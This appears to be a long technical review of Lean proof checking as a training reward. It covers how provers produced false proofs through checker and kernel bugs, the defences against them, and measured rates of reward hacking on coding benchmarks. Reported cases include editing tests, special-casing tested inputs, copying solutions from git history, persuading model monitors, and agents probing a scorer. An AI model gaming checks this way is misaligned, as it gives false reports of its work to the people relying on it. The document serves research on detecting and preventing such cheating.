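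Reinforcement learning can train a model to repeat a rare accident like this. Suppose a model samples 32 proofs of a theorem that it can't prove, and the checker accepts one of them because of a bug. By the GRPO formula, the false proof gets an advantage of √31, or about +5.6, and each of the other 31 gets −0.18. The update therefore reinforces the false proof much more strongly than a valid proof of a theorem that the model proves half the time, which gets only +1. Rute stresses that the model doesn't have to plan to cheat. It tries millions of things, one of them happens to trigger a bug, and training makes it do the same thing again.

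It is harder to tell whether this happened to DeepSeek's model. In the same thread, Chris Bailey, who wrote one of the independent checkers for Lean, asked whether the bug had only inflated the reported results or had also made the model worse. A developer who goes by GasStationManager answered that the model was worse, because it had probably learned to repeat the trick where correct feedback could have taught it a real proof. This inference is reasonable, but it isn't based on a comparison of the model before and after reinforcement learning.

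### The August 2026 audit

More than a year later, Vamshi and Yang measured how many of the model's accepted proofs were false. They were testing their tree search on three provers (DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7B version of Kimina-Prover) and four benchmarks (miniF2F, PutnamBench and two sets of physics problems). Their software counted a proof as successful if it compiled and a scan found no `sorry`. They then added `#print axioms` to every successful proof, recompiled it, and rejected it if the theorem depended on `sorryAx`.

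They found false proofs from only one prover on one benchmark. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench's 659 problems.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

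With 128 attempts per problem, more than 40% of the apparent solutions were false. Under ordinary sampling, increasing the number of attempts from 32 to 128 seemed to solve five more problems, but only one of those five solutions was real. More attempts give the model more chances to hit the bug as well as to prove the theorem, and on problems this hard it hit the bug more often.

Tree search produced more false proofs than sampling did, but Vamshi and Yang do not claim that the search caused the difference, and their results give little reason to think it did. With 128 attempts, false proofs made up 44% of the solutions from sampling and 43% of those from search, so search seems to have increased real and false proofs by about the same proportion. With 32 attempts, the shares were 31% and 41%, but each comes from a single run with few false proofs.

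No successful proof by Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or Kimina-Prover depended on `sorryAx`. The result for Goedel-Prover-V2 is a little surprising, because its developers started its training with proofs written by the two DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models. Either they filtered out the false proofs, or there were too few for the new model to learn to imitate them.

DeepSeek's model sometimes tried the same trick on the other benchmarks, but none of those attempts succeeded. On one physics set, the trick appeared for only 1 of 200 problems. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model lacked the knowledge of formal physics needed to write the surrounding code the trick requires. This can't be the whole explanation, since the trick also failed on miniF2F, whose competition problems are familiar to the model.

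It is also unclear which versions of Lean have the bug. Voss remembered that Lean 4.13.0 had fixed it by accident, but Vamshi and Yang confirmed that proofs with this pattern still depended on `sorryAx` in Lean 4.15.0. Either the fix was incomplete or their checking software had a similar gap. In both cases, a team that updated Lean and assumed the problem was gone would have reported 44 solved problems instead of 25.

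### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel exists to catch mistakes made elsewhere, and it regularly does. In August 2026, for example, Lean's developers fixed a bug that could make `grind`, an automated tactic, treat one number as two different values. In one case, `grind` had produced a faulty proof, which the kernel rejected.

A soundness bug lets the kernel itself accept a proof of False. Anything follows from False, so one such bug is enough to "prove" every theorem. Lean's developers fixed two in July 2026.

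Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, published on 22 July, describe the first bug. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Exploiting it would require a malicious metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file and can construct definitions directly, running in the same process as the kernel. A program in that position already has cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, so the bug created no new danger. It did not affect Comparator, which exports a finished proof and rechecks it outside the original process.

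#### The Collatz "disproof"

The second bug was more serious. It became public through the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule: if the number is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives these dates in his postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

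The fault was in the kernel's handling of inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Some definitions are nested, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. For a nested definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If the auxiliary type did not use one of the definition's arguments, the kernel never checked that argument, so an invalid one could lead to a contradiction. Lean's elaborator does check these arguments, so ordinary source code would have produced an error. The false proof used a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel.

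Comparator couldn't stop this proof, because the faulty definition survived the export and comparator rechecks it with the same kernel. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not share the kernel's bug, but that version had an unrelated one. The proof was constructed so that the expression Lean's kernel never inspected was one that this version wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it had been fixed, about a week before anyone reported the kernel bug.

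Accounts differ on whether Kumar did this on purpose, but the first-hand sources describe a deliberate demonstration. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 credit Kumar with discovering the kernel bug and demonstrating how one proof could exploit it together with a bug in an independent checker. De Moura's description of how the two exploits fit together also makes an honest mistake very unlikely. It is less clear why Kumar's proof matched a bug that someone else had just reported. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become good enough to find bugs of this kind.

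#### More bugs, in Lean and elsewhere

Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, published on 10 August, list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July, and one possible bug. Two of the five affect comparator when it relies on Lean's kernel alone. One is the Collatz bug, and in the other, the kernel could fail to recognise that a type was a proposition. The release also adds several checks that fix no known bug but make it harder to get a false proof past the kernel.

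Other proof assistants have the same problem. People working with Claude found seven bugs in Rocq, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, mentions past soundness bugs in Isabelle.

No reinforcement learning run is known to have turned up any of these kernel bugs or to have rewarded a model for fooling a kernel. Hulin and Kumar used AI models as assistants. DeepSeek's false proofs, the documented case from a trained prover, relied only on a faulty tactic and a carelessly written script.

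### Five defences

The checks a developer can apply to a proof differ a lot in strength. The weakest is a scan for `sorry`, in the source text or in Lean's warnings. It catches a model that openly leaves a gap, but in the August 2026 audit it missed all 19 false proofs that tree search found with 128 attempts.

#### Axiom audit

An axiom audit catches those 19, along with proofs that add their own axioms. In September 2026, it also exposed a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the security company Trail of Bits describes in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by compiling a program and running it. This is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but the result is only as reliable as the compiler and all the compiled code.

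While using GPT-5.6 for code review, researchers at Trail of Bits came across a fault in a built-in Lean function for cutting up text. The function's compiled version sometimes disagreed with its logical definition. In one case, the definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned a full sentence. The proof used the two answers to derive a contradiction, which implies Fermat's theorem. Lean displayed the usual marks of a correct proof. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

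The kernel was sound in this case too, because `native_decide` adds an axiom for each result it takes from compiled code. The audit listed that axiom next to the three standard ones, but an auditor still has to decide whether to accept it. Voss recalls that Harmonic's proofs for the 2025 Olympiad used `native_decide`, and that Kim Morrison had to review each use by hand and concluded that they were fine, though a bit scary because they had triggered internal errors in Lean.

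Some false proofs use no extra axioms. Rute gives the example of a file that redefines the plus sign as multiplication and then "proves" that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid for the new meaning of the sign. The file compiles, lean4checker accepts it, the audit finds nothing, and Lean still displays 1 + 0 = 0 when a user prints the theorem.

#### Comparing statements

To catch a redefined plus sign, a checker has to compare the submitted theorem with a separately written, trusted version. It must compare them in Lean's core language, where the sign's different meanings are visible. GasStationManager's tool SafeVerify does this, and it also replays the proof through the kernel and audits its axioms.

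*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) showed in January that a malformed object inside a compiled Lean file could make both SafeVerify and lean4checker accept a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. GasStationManager released a fix within six hours. Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, thought similar tricks were almost certainly possible, since any tool that loads a compiled file also loads whatever an attacker has put in it.

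#### Comparator

Comparator rejected Hanson's proof. It treats the compiled file as potentially hostile, so it never loads that file into the checking process. Instead, it has the proof written out as text and reads the text back in, and Hanson's malformed object did not survive the conversion. Böving describes the everyday Lean program as a fast version that trusts its user, and Comparator is for cases where that trust isn't justified.

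In December 2025 Rute called it a beta version at best and said he didn't know whether anyone used it. It also doesn't protect against bugs in Lean's kernel that survive the export, as the Collatz proof showed in July.

#### Independent checkers

A second kernel written by different people can catch errors that the first one misses. The current version of nanoda rejects the Collatz proof, and the release notes for Lean 4.33.0 recommend using such a checker to guard against the two bugs that get past comparator. But a second checker helps only if it is up to date and really independent. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its authors had copied the kernel's approach to inductive types.

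The following table compares the defences on five false proofs, assuming that the checker allows only the three standard axioms. Where nobody reported a test, the entry follows from how the check works.

| False proof | Scan for `sorry` | Axiom audit | SafeVerify | Comparator with Lean's kernel | Comparator and current nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's hidden gap (2025) | misses it | catches it | catches it | catches it | catches it |
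| Redefined plus sign (2025) | misses it | misses it | catches it | catches it | catches it |
| Malformed object (January 2026) | misses it | misses it | missed it until the fix | catches it | catches it |
| Collatz "disproof" (July 2026) | misses it | misses it | missed it until the kernel fix | missed it until the kernel fix | catches it |
| Fermat through compiled code (September 2026) | misses it | catches it | catches it | catches it | catches it |

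### What training can afford

The strongest checks are also the slowest. Bailey argued in 2025 that replaying a proof together with everything it depends on makes sense for an important result but takes too much time and computing power for a training loop. Training DeepSeek-Prover-V2 required checking 8,192 proofs before each weight update. Developers are therefore likely to use weaker checks in training than mathematicians use on a famous theorem, although training gives a model the most chances to find a bug.

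An axiom audit takes one extra command per proof and would have removed every false proof that Vamshi and Yang found, so developers have little reason to omit it. Comparing statements matters whenever the model can write its own definitions. To look for other false proofs, a developer could run comparator and nanoda on a random sample of accepted proofs, and on any theorem that the model suddenly starts proving after failing for a long time. Sampling can't catch every false proof, but a trick that training has reinforced should soon become common enough to appear in the sample.

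Lean files can also run arbitrary code, so a model that fooled the checker might do more harm than inflating its score. GasStationManager worried that a model could learn an exploit in training and keep using it after release. The model could then claim to have proved that its code does one thing when it does another, and people would trust the code because of the proof.

### How many kernels are enough?

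De Moura argues that an independent checker still works as a defence after the Collatz case, because the false proof needed two different bugs in two different programs. Users just need current versions of both. The organisation behind Lean has promised to invest in more testing and more independent kernels.

Requiring several checkers to accept the same proof can make it harder for a false one to get through. Suppose each checker has an exploitable bug on 5% of days. If the bugs occur independently, two checkers are both vulnerable on 0.25% of days, and three are all vulnerable on about 0.01%. The attacker also has to fit all the exploits into one proof.

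Bugs in different checkers are not fully independent. Lean4lean inherited a bug from the official kernel, and people who write separate checkers may misunderstand the same difficult rule, especially for inductive types. If Breitner is right about the timing, a strong new model can also expose bugs in several checkers within a few weeks of each other. The risk is then highest just after such a model appears, before anyone has fixed the bugs it exposes. A kernel with a formal proof of its own correctness would help more, if its specification is right, than another kernel without such a proof.

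In September 2026, two people who work on formal verification made a public bet on this question. One of them expects that within a year, someone will publish an AI-written Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator but is flawed. For the proof to count, at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it, and the flaw must take at least 48 hours to find. The loser will pay 256 dollars to a charity the winner chooses.

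The person betting on a false proof argues that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on proof checking, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He also wonders whether reward hacking first exposed some of the soundness bugs that OpenAI reported to Lean's developers, but he has no evidence that it did.

His opponent, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he is betting that experts will find the flaw quickly. An exploit usually needs unusual code, which can be hidden in only a limited number of places. Experts can also export the suspicious proof as plain data and examine it with their own tools, without running any of the attacker's code. In the Collatz case, anyone who printed the faulty definition as source code and recompiled it would have got an error immediately.

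The Collatz proof partly supports him. Three days passed before anyone reported the underlying bug, but according to his opponent in the bet, everyone who reviewed the proof could tell that it was cheating, and so could Claude. Experts also had strong reasons to doubt the claim it proved. A small exploit would be much harder to notice in a project like Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines and a conclusion everyone already believes. The metaprogrammer concedes that the volume of AI-written code worries him.

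The terms of the bet also allow for a subtly wrong formal statement, which checking the proof with more kernels would not catch. Impossible and oversimplified statements remained in miniF2F for years while many teams used it. A false proof may well survive for 48 hours, but the cause seems more likely to be a faulty definition somewhere in a long development than a bug shared by every checker.

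## How does proof checking compare with unit tests and model graders as a reward?

Besides checking proofs, a developer can reward a model by comparing its final answer with an answer key, running its program against unit tests (short checks that a program returns the expected output for particular inputs), or having a second language model grade its written argument. All four methods can fail, and the table shows how they differ.

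| Reward | What a pass certifies | Typical cheat | Cost of a check | Tasks it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer matching | The answer equals the one in the key | Guessing, or reaching the answer by bad reasoning | Almost nothing | Problems with a short, known answer |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Recognising the tested inputs, or changing the tests | One run of the program, usually in a sandbox | Software that has good tests |
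| Proof checking | The formal statement has a valid proof | Using a gap in the checking software or a faulty statement | One run of Lean | Anything that someone has stated formally |
| Model grader | A language model found no serious flaw | A wrong argument that convinces the grader | One or more long model answers | Any written argument |

Nobody appears to have published what all four checks cost to run on the same tasks. A proof check needs no language model, and a training run can do many at once. Vamshi and Yang, for example, used Kimina Lean Server, which keeps a pool of Lean processes running and sends proofs to them in parallel. Writing the formal statement beforehand takes more work than checking the proof.

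### What each reward leaves unchecked

A correct final answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, argue that grading only answers inflates scores in this way. They asked models to write short proofs in a simple formal notation that a program can check. OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a competition with numerical answers, but 6% on one set of these proof-writing tasks. Part of that gap may come from the unfamiliar notation. Answer matching also cannot grade proofs of theorems, because the problem already states the conclusion.

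Unit tests check only the inputs that someone thought to include. Suppose a program should find the first position of a number in a list. If a test searches for 7 in the list 3, 7, 9 and expects position 1, counting from 0, a program that always returns 1 will pass it.

A program verifier can rule this out, because it tries to prove that the program meets its specification on every input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the specification for this search. The program must return the position where the number first occurs, or the length of the list if the number does not occur, so the program that always returns 1 fails.

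### How often models cheat on tests

To measure cheating, researchers have to know which passes are dishonest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, for instance by requiring a function that recognises primes to reject 7. It tells models to follow the instructions and report faulty tests, so any model that passes the altered tests has broken the rules.

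GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tasks when they came from real software projects, but only 2.9% when they were self-contained programming puzzles. Some models disobeyed instructions and edited the tests. Others wrote a special case for the tested input, or counted the test's calls to a function and changed the result on the second call. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, so a test could compare it with two different words and pass both times. This trick resembles the Lean file that redefines the plus sign.

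Small changes to the setup had a large effect on how often models cheated. On one set of puzzles, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Letting it stop and ask for human help cut the rate from 54% to 9% on one version of the software tasks. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

These rates don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1 also included a test with impossible tasks, but according to Zhong and colleagues, the card didn't disclose how Anthropic built or scored them.

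In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for cheating on ordinary benchmarks. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They had language models read the records of successful attempts and confirm cheating only with evidence of a specific trick, of intent, and of a connection to the grade. The table gives the share of passed tasks on SWEBench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, that had at least one confirmed case.

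| Model | Passed tasks examined | Tasks with confirmed cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |

Many of the cheating models found the official solution in the project's git history, the record of its past versions. The newest models do this much less. Passing fewer of the exploitable tasks doesn't fully explain the drop, because Fable 5 still had a rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. But test conditions, including network access, differed between models, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the change comes from training.

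Attempts to cheat don't always succeed. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, recorded 1,300 runs. The agent tried to cheat at least once in 13.8% of them, and in 10.2% it submitted work that tried to bypass the checks. None of the attempts that the audit identified earned a reward.

Models may also cheat more when they can see how they are scored. Luo and colleagues cite a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another. One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could see the scoring function in the first benchmark.

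These percentages measure different things. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies how cheating emerges in training, divides the number of cheating solutions by the number that pass the visible tests. If it divided by all solutions, a model that failed every test would have a cheating rate of zero. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), warns against pooling rates for different kinds of reward hacking. The figures above are also for finished models, while a reward has to resist exploitation by a model that is still training on it.

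### Why cheating on a task matters elsewhere

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave more widely. A developer who trains on a reward that is easy to cheat may therefore get a model that is less trustworthy in general, not just worse at programming. This is the main safety reason for wanting a reward that resists cheating.

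Zhong and colleagues describe a similar, earlier result from 2024, when Denison and colleagues trained language models on simple environments that were easy to exploit. The models then cheated in more complex environments, and some changed their own reward function and training code and tried to avoid detection.

Reinforcement learning may also increase cheating without anyone intending it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use tools, found the highest rate of cheating, 13.9%, in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek made that model by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of only 0.6%. This comparison covers one pair of models, and capable models don't always cheat on the benchmark, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had rates of 0%.

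It is not known whether a prover that learned to exploit a proof checker would misbehave in other settings.

### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematical arguments have no formal version, so a developer who wants to train on them needs a grader that can read ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained such a grader and then used its grades as the reward for a model that writes proofs.

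They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof and had a language model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. If the experts' score is s and the grader's is s′, the grader's reward is

$$R = 1 - |s' - s|$$

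A grader that gives 1 to a proof that the experts scored 0.5 therefore earns 0.5.

With this reward, the grader can correctly give a wrong proof a score of 0 but justify the score with an error that doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues used experts' ratings of the grader's comments to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults listed by the grader are real and justify the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing faults lowered the reward. The average rating of the grader's comments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced those ratings, so the grader may have learned partly to write comments that it rates highly, even if they are no more accurate.

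The proof writer needed a similar correction. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one answer, it tended to label the proof correct even when the grader could easily find errors. Shao and colleagues based 76% of the total reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. The self-assessment's part depends on how well it predicts the grader's score and whether the faults it lists are real. The table shows the total reward when the meta-verifier finds nothing wrong with the comments.

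| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A writer that has failed to find a proof earns more reward by admitting it, if the grader detects the failure. But the self-assessment is rewarded for matching the grader's score, so if the grader accepts a false proof, the writer gets the full reward both for the proof and for calling it complete.

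As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot and experts took longer to grade its proofs, so the team automated most of the grading. The grader analysed each proof many times. The meta-verifier then checked each alleged fault repeatedly, and a majority vote decided whether the fault was real. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no alleged fault was confirmed. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human grading entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its scores agreed well with experts' judgements.

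The resulting system did very well in contests without using any formal statements. Human experts gave its best proofs 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four problems and earned partial credit on a fifth.

These scores required repeated grading, whereas Lean needs to check a finished proof only once. For each hard problem, the system starts with 64 proofs and grades each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 gradings. It can then run up to 16 rounds of revision, each producing 512 new proofs. If every new proof also gets 64 gradings, one problem can require more than half a million.

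#### Can a wrong proof persuade the grader?

Repeated grading works well when the grader's mistakes are random. If a grader misses an error half the time, independently on each reading, it will almost never miss it 64 times in a row. But if it tends to accept a certain kind of bad argument, all 64 readings can miss the same error. Training makes this more likely because it rewards the model writing the proofs for using such arguments. In DeepSeek's contest search, the same model writes and grades the proofs, so it may also miss errors when grading for the same reasons it made them when writing.

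Models can catch some of their own errors, which gives some reason for optimism about self-grading. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often make a faulty step in a proof but reject the same step when given it in isolation.

The best examples of persuasion come from code. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 look for cheating in the records of their experiment. They caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the programming puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a program use new names for two database settings. The faulty test required the old name to take priority, so the model wrote the code that way and explained that this kept the program compatible with older code. Claude Opus 4 accepted the explanation. Neither monitor was trained as a grader the way DeepSeek's was, so DeepSeek's may be harder to fool.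 Still, a plausible explanation can change a language model's verdict but not that of Lean's kernel, which checks only the formal proof.

### Does an unforgeable reward end reward hacking?

The case for proof rewards is that a model can't cheat if it can't forge a proof. But *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports that the share of passing proofs jumped around the 80th step of reinforcement learning because Meituan's prover had found ways to cheat. The reward software checked that the file compiled and that the theorem was unchanged, but the model could still edit the rest of the file, including imports and helper definitions.

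Meituan's team added a check for forbidden constructs and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the proofs that two models wrote for 1,024 training theorems. One model had continued with the old reward to step 100, and the other had trained with the repaired reward to step 96.

| Proofs that pass | Old reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| Also keeps the theorem unchanged | 999 | 702 |
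| Also passes the new check | 286 | 499 |

When the model was trained with the old reward, 71% of its proofs that passed the old checks failed the new one. It also wrote far fewer valid proofs than the model trained with the repaired reward. This supports the suspicion that DeepSeek's prover got worse because it learned a trick instead of mathematics. Even with the repaired reward, 203 of the 702 proofs that passed the old checks (29%) failed the new one. Either the model still cheated fairly often, or the new check also rejects some harmless proofs.

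The model could forge the reward because it controlled part of the text that gave the theorem its meaning. The argument for proof checking is much stronger when someone else sets the whole statement, including every definition it relies on, and the check runs where the model can't tamper with it.

Ma and colleagues applied the first condition to verified programs. The model has to return the specification unchanged, and the software checks that the two versions match exactly. It also searches for commands that make the verifier assume a claim without proof. A fully verified program scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that passes only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less, so a detected cheat never scores higher than an honest partial proof. The search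 for assumptions is reliable only if its list of forbidden commands is complete, whereas an axiom audit in Lean checks which axioms the finished proof depends on.

Developers can also show a model the entire fixed statement it has to prove, because seeing it doesn't help the model cheat on the proof. They have to hide unit tests, since a model that sees them can write code that works only on those inputs.

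#### When the model writes the statement

Proof checking offers less protection if the model also chooses what to prove, since it can then pick something easy. Ma and colleagues cite two studies that found weakened specifications when models wrote both the specification and the code.

Even a genuine proof may cover only part of the task. In one experiment, the model had to repair a real software project and also write a small verified program that captured the behaviour the repair should produce. After training, 88.1% of the small programs passed verification, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's hidden tests. The proofs applied only to the small programs, and the unit tests caught failures in the repairs that the proofs did not cover.

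#### When the model can reach the scorer

A model that can change files on the computer that scores it could alter the script that reads Lean's result instead of forging a proof. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into another company's systems, and METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

The defence against cheating is the same for every kind of reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on software repairs in which the developers tested each repair in a separate environment, so the model couldn't carry changes from its own computer into the scoring. They also removed later versions of each project that might reveal the solution, and a language model inspected every passing repair for cheating. Developers also have to test such barriers. When Luo and colleagues blocked a route that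 a model had used to reach a hidden solution, the same information sometimes remained available by another.

How well a reward is isolated from the model could account for much of the difference between good and bad rewards. Unit tests that a model can neither see nor change are much harder to cheat than visible ones, while a proof reward with an editable context was wrong about most of the proofs it accepted. No known published study compares how often the same model cheats under proof rewards and under test rewards, so the size of any advantage from the proof itself is unknown. Ma and colleagues' environment would be well suited to this comparison because it can both run a program and verify it.

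## Does training on formal proofs improve informal reasoning?

Most mathematics is written in ordinary language, so proof rewards would be more valuable if they also improved informal reasoning, meaning mathematics done without a proof assistant. People who say that formal training helps may mean that a prover itself gets better at ordinary problems, but the tests of this are too small to show whether proof rewards have that effect. They may also mean that Lean can be used to select good answers or training examples for other models, which does help, usually by modest amounts. The reverse claim, that skill in ordinary mathematics makes a better prover, is a separate one.

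### Testing provers without Lean

Yuan and colleagues tested provers in ordinary language with MathAdv, their August 2026 benchmark of university mathematics. Its 321 problems cover 13 fields, including probability, topology and logic. Experts rewrote many of them as questions that can be answered without Lean. The 81 direct-answer questions ask for a value or formula, and the 293 multiple-choice questions mostly ask which theorem or idea would help.

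One problem is about a random walk that moves up by 1 with probability p and down by 1 otherwise. It stops when it reaches a negative number a or a positive number b. The original task is to prove a given formula, in terms of a, b and p, for the expected number of steps when p is not 1/2.

The direct-answer version leaves out the formula, and the model has to supply it. The multiple-choice version lists five results from probability theory, and the correct choice is the optional stopping theorem. A model could find the formula without being able to prove it, or recognise the theorem without knowing how to apply it.

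The table shows the main results. SFT means supervised fine-tuning, and DPO trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

| Model | Lean proofs | Direct answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base | 1.3% | 25.9% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, fine-tuned | 9.1% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after reinforcement learning | 11.3% | 37.0% | 33.9% |
| The same, listed with RMaxTS | 16.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |
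| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.6% | 4.9% | 21.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 11.3% | 4.9% | 19.5% |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B | 13.1% | 39.5% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% |

The Lean percentages correspond to a total of 320 problems, but only 298 have Lean statements, so the percentages may be slightly too low. The number of Lean attempts also varied by model, from 32 for GPT-5.4 to 128 for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5.

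#### Direct answers

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's scores on direct answers correspond to 21 correct out of 81 before fine-tuning, 26 after fine-tuning and 30 after reinforcement learning. Even if reinforcement learning gained four answers and lost none, this would be weak evidence of improvement, because four random changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight.

The fine-tuning gain is also hard to attribute to formal proofs, because DeepSeek's fine-tuning data included natural-language explanations written by a larger model. These explanations could have taught the prover to solve informal problems.

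The RMaxTS row gives a rough idea of the noise. RMaxTS searches for Lean proofs and has no obvious role in answering ordinary questions, so both rows should describe the same model. Yet the second row has four more correct direct answers and about 14 more correct multiple-choice answers. Differences as large as the apparent gain from reinforcement learning can therefore arise without further training.

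#### Multiple choice

The drop in multiple-choice scores is too large to be chance. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 gave about 60 fewer correct answers after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning raised the count by only about four. The loss therefore happened before the model received any proof rewards through GRPO, although Lean had selected many of the fine-tuning proofs.

The model may have lost knowledge, or it may have stopped following the instructions. For multiple choice, it had to return a single letter in parentheses, and the software required an exact match with the answer key. A model trained on millions of Lean examples might write a proof or an explanation instead. If it could still answer 53% of the questions correctly but followed the format only 61% of the time, it would score about 32%. Scoring was more lenient for direct answers, where the model had up to five attempts at each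 question. If a simple comparison failed, a language model judged whether the final answer was equivalent to the correct one. A format problem could therefore lower the multiple-choice score while the direct-answer score rose.

Goedel-Prover did worse on both kinds of question. Each version answered only four of the 81 direct questions correctly, and the multiple-choice scores were close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Yuan and colleagues think the model's abilities are tied to Lean. But a score near 20% doesn't prove it was guessing, because a model that answered half the questions in the right format and got 42% of those right would score about the same. Goedel-Prover-SFT proved as many theorems as GPT-5.4 but was nearly useless for ordinary questions, whether because it lost knowledge or the ability to follow instructions.

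#### Equivalent problems

The experts also rewrote 30 problems so that they looked different but needed the same mathematics. One original problem asks for a proof that the set of all weighted averages of three points is a certain triangle. The new version asks for a proof that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the three points. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

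Goedel-Prover-V2 proved six problems only in their original form and none only in their rewritten form. For DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 after reinforcement learning, the counts were four and two. These numbers are small, and the general model DeepSeek-R1 also proved four problems only in their original form and none only in their rewritten form. But if a prover's success depends on how a problem is presented in Lean, its skill is less likely to carry over to problems in English.

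### Can a prover keep its general ability?

Developers can try to preserve a prover's other skills by mixing general data into its formal training. Meituan did this with conversation, science, coding and other data, some of it taken directly from the training set for LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, the company's general reasoning model.

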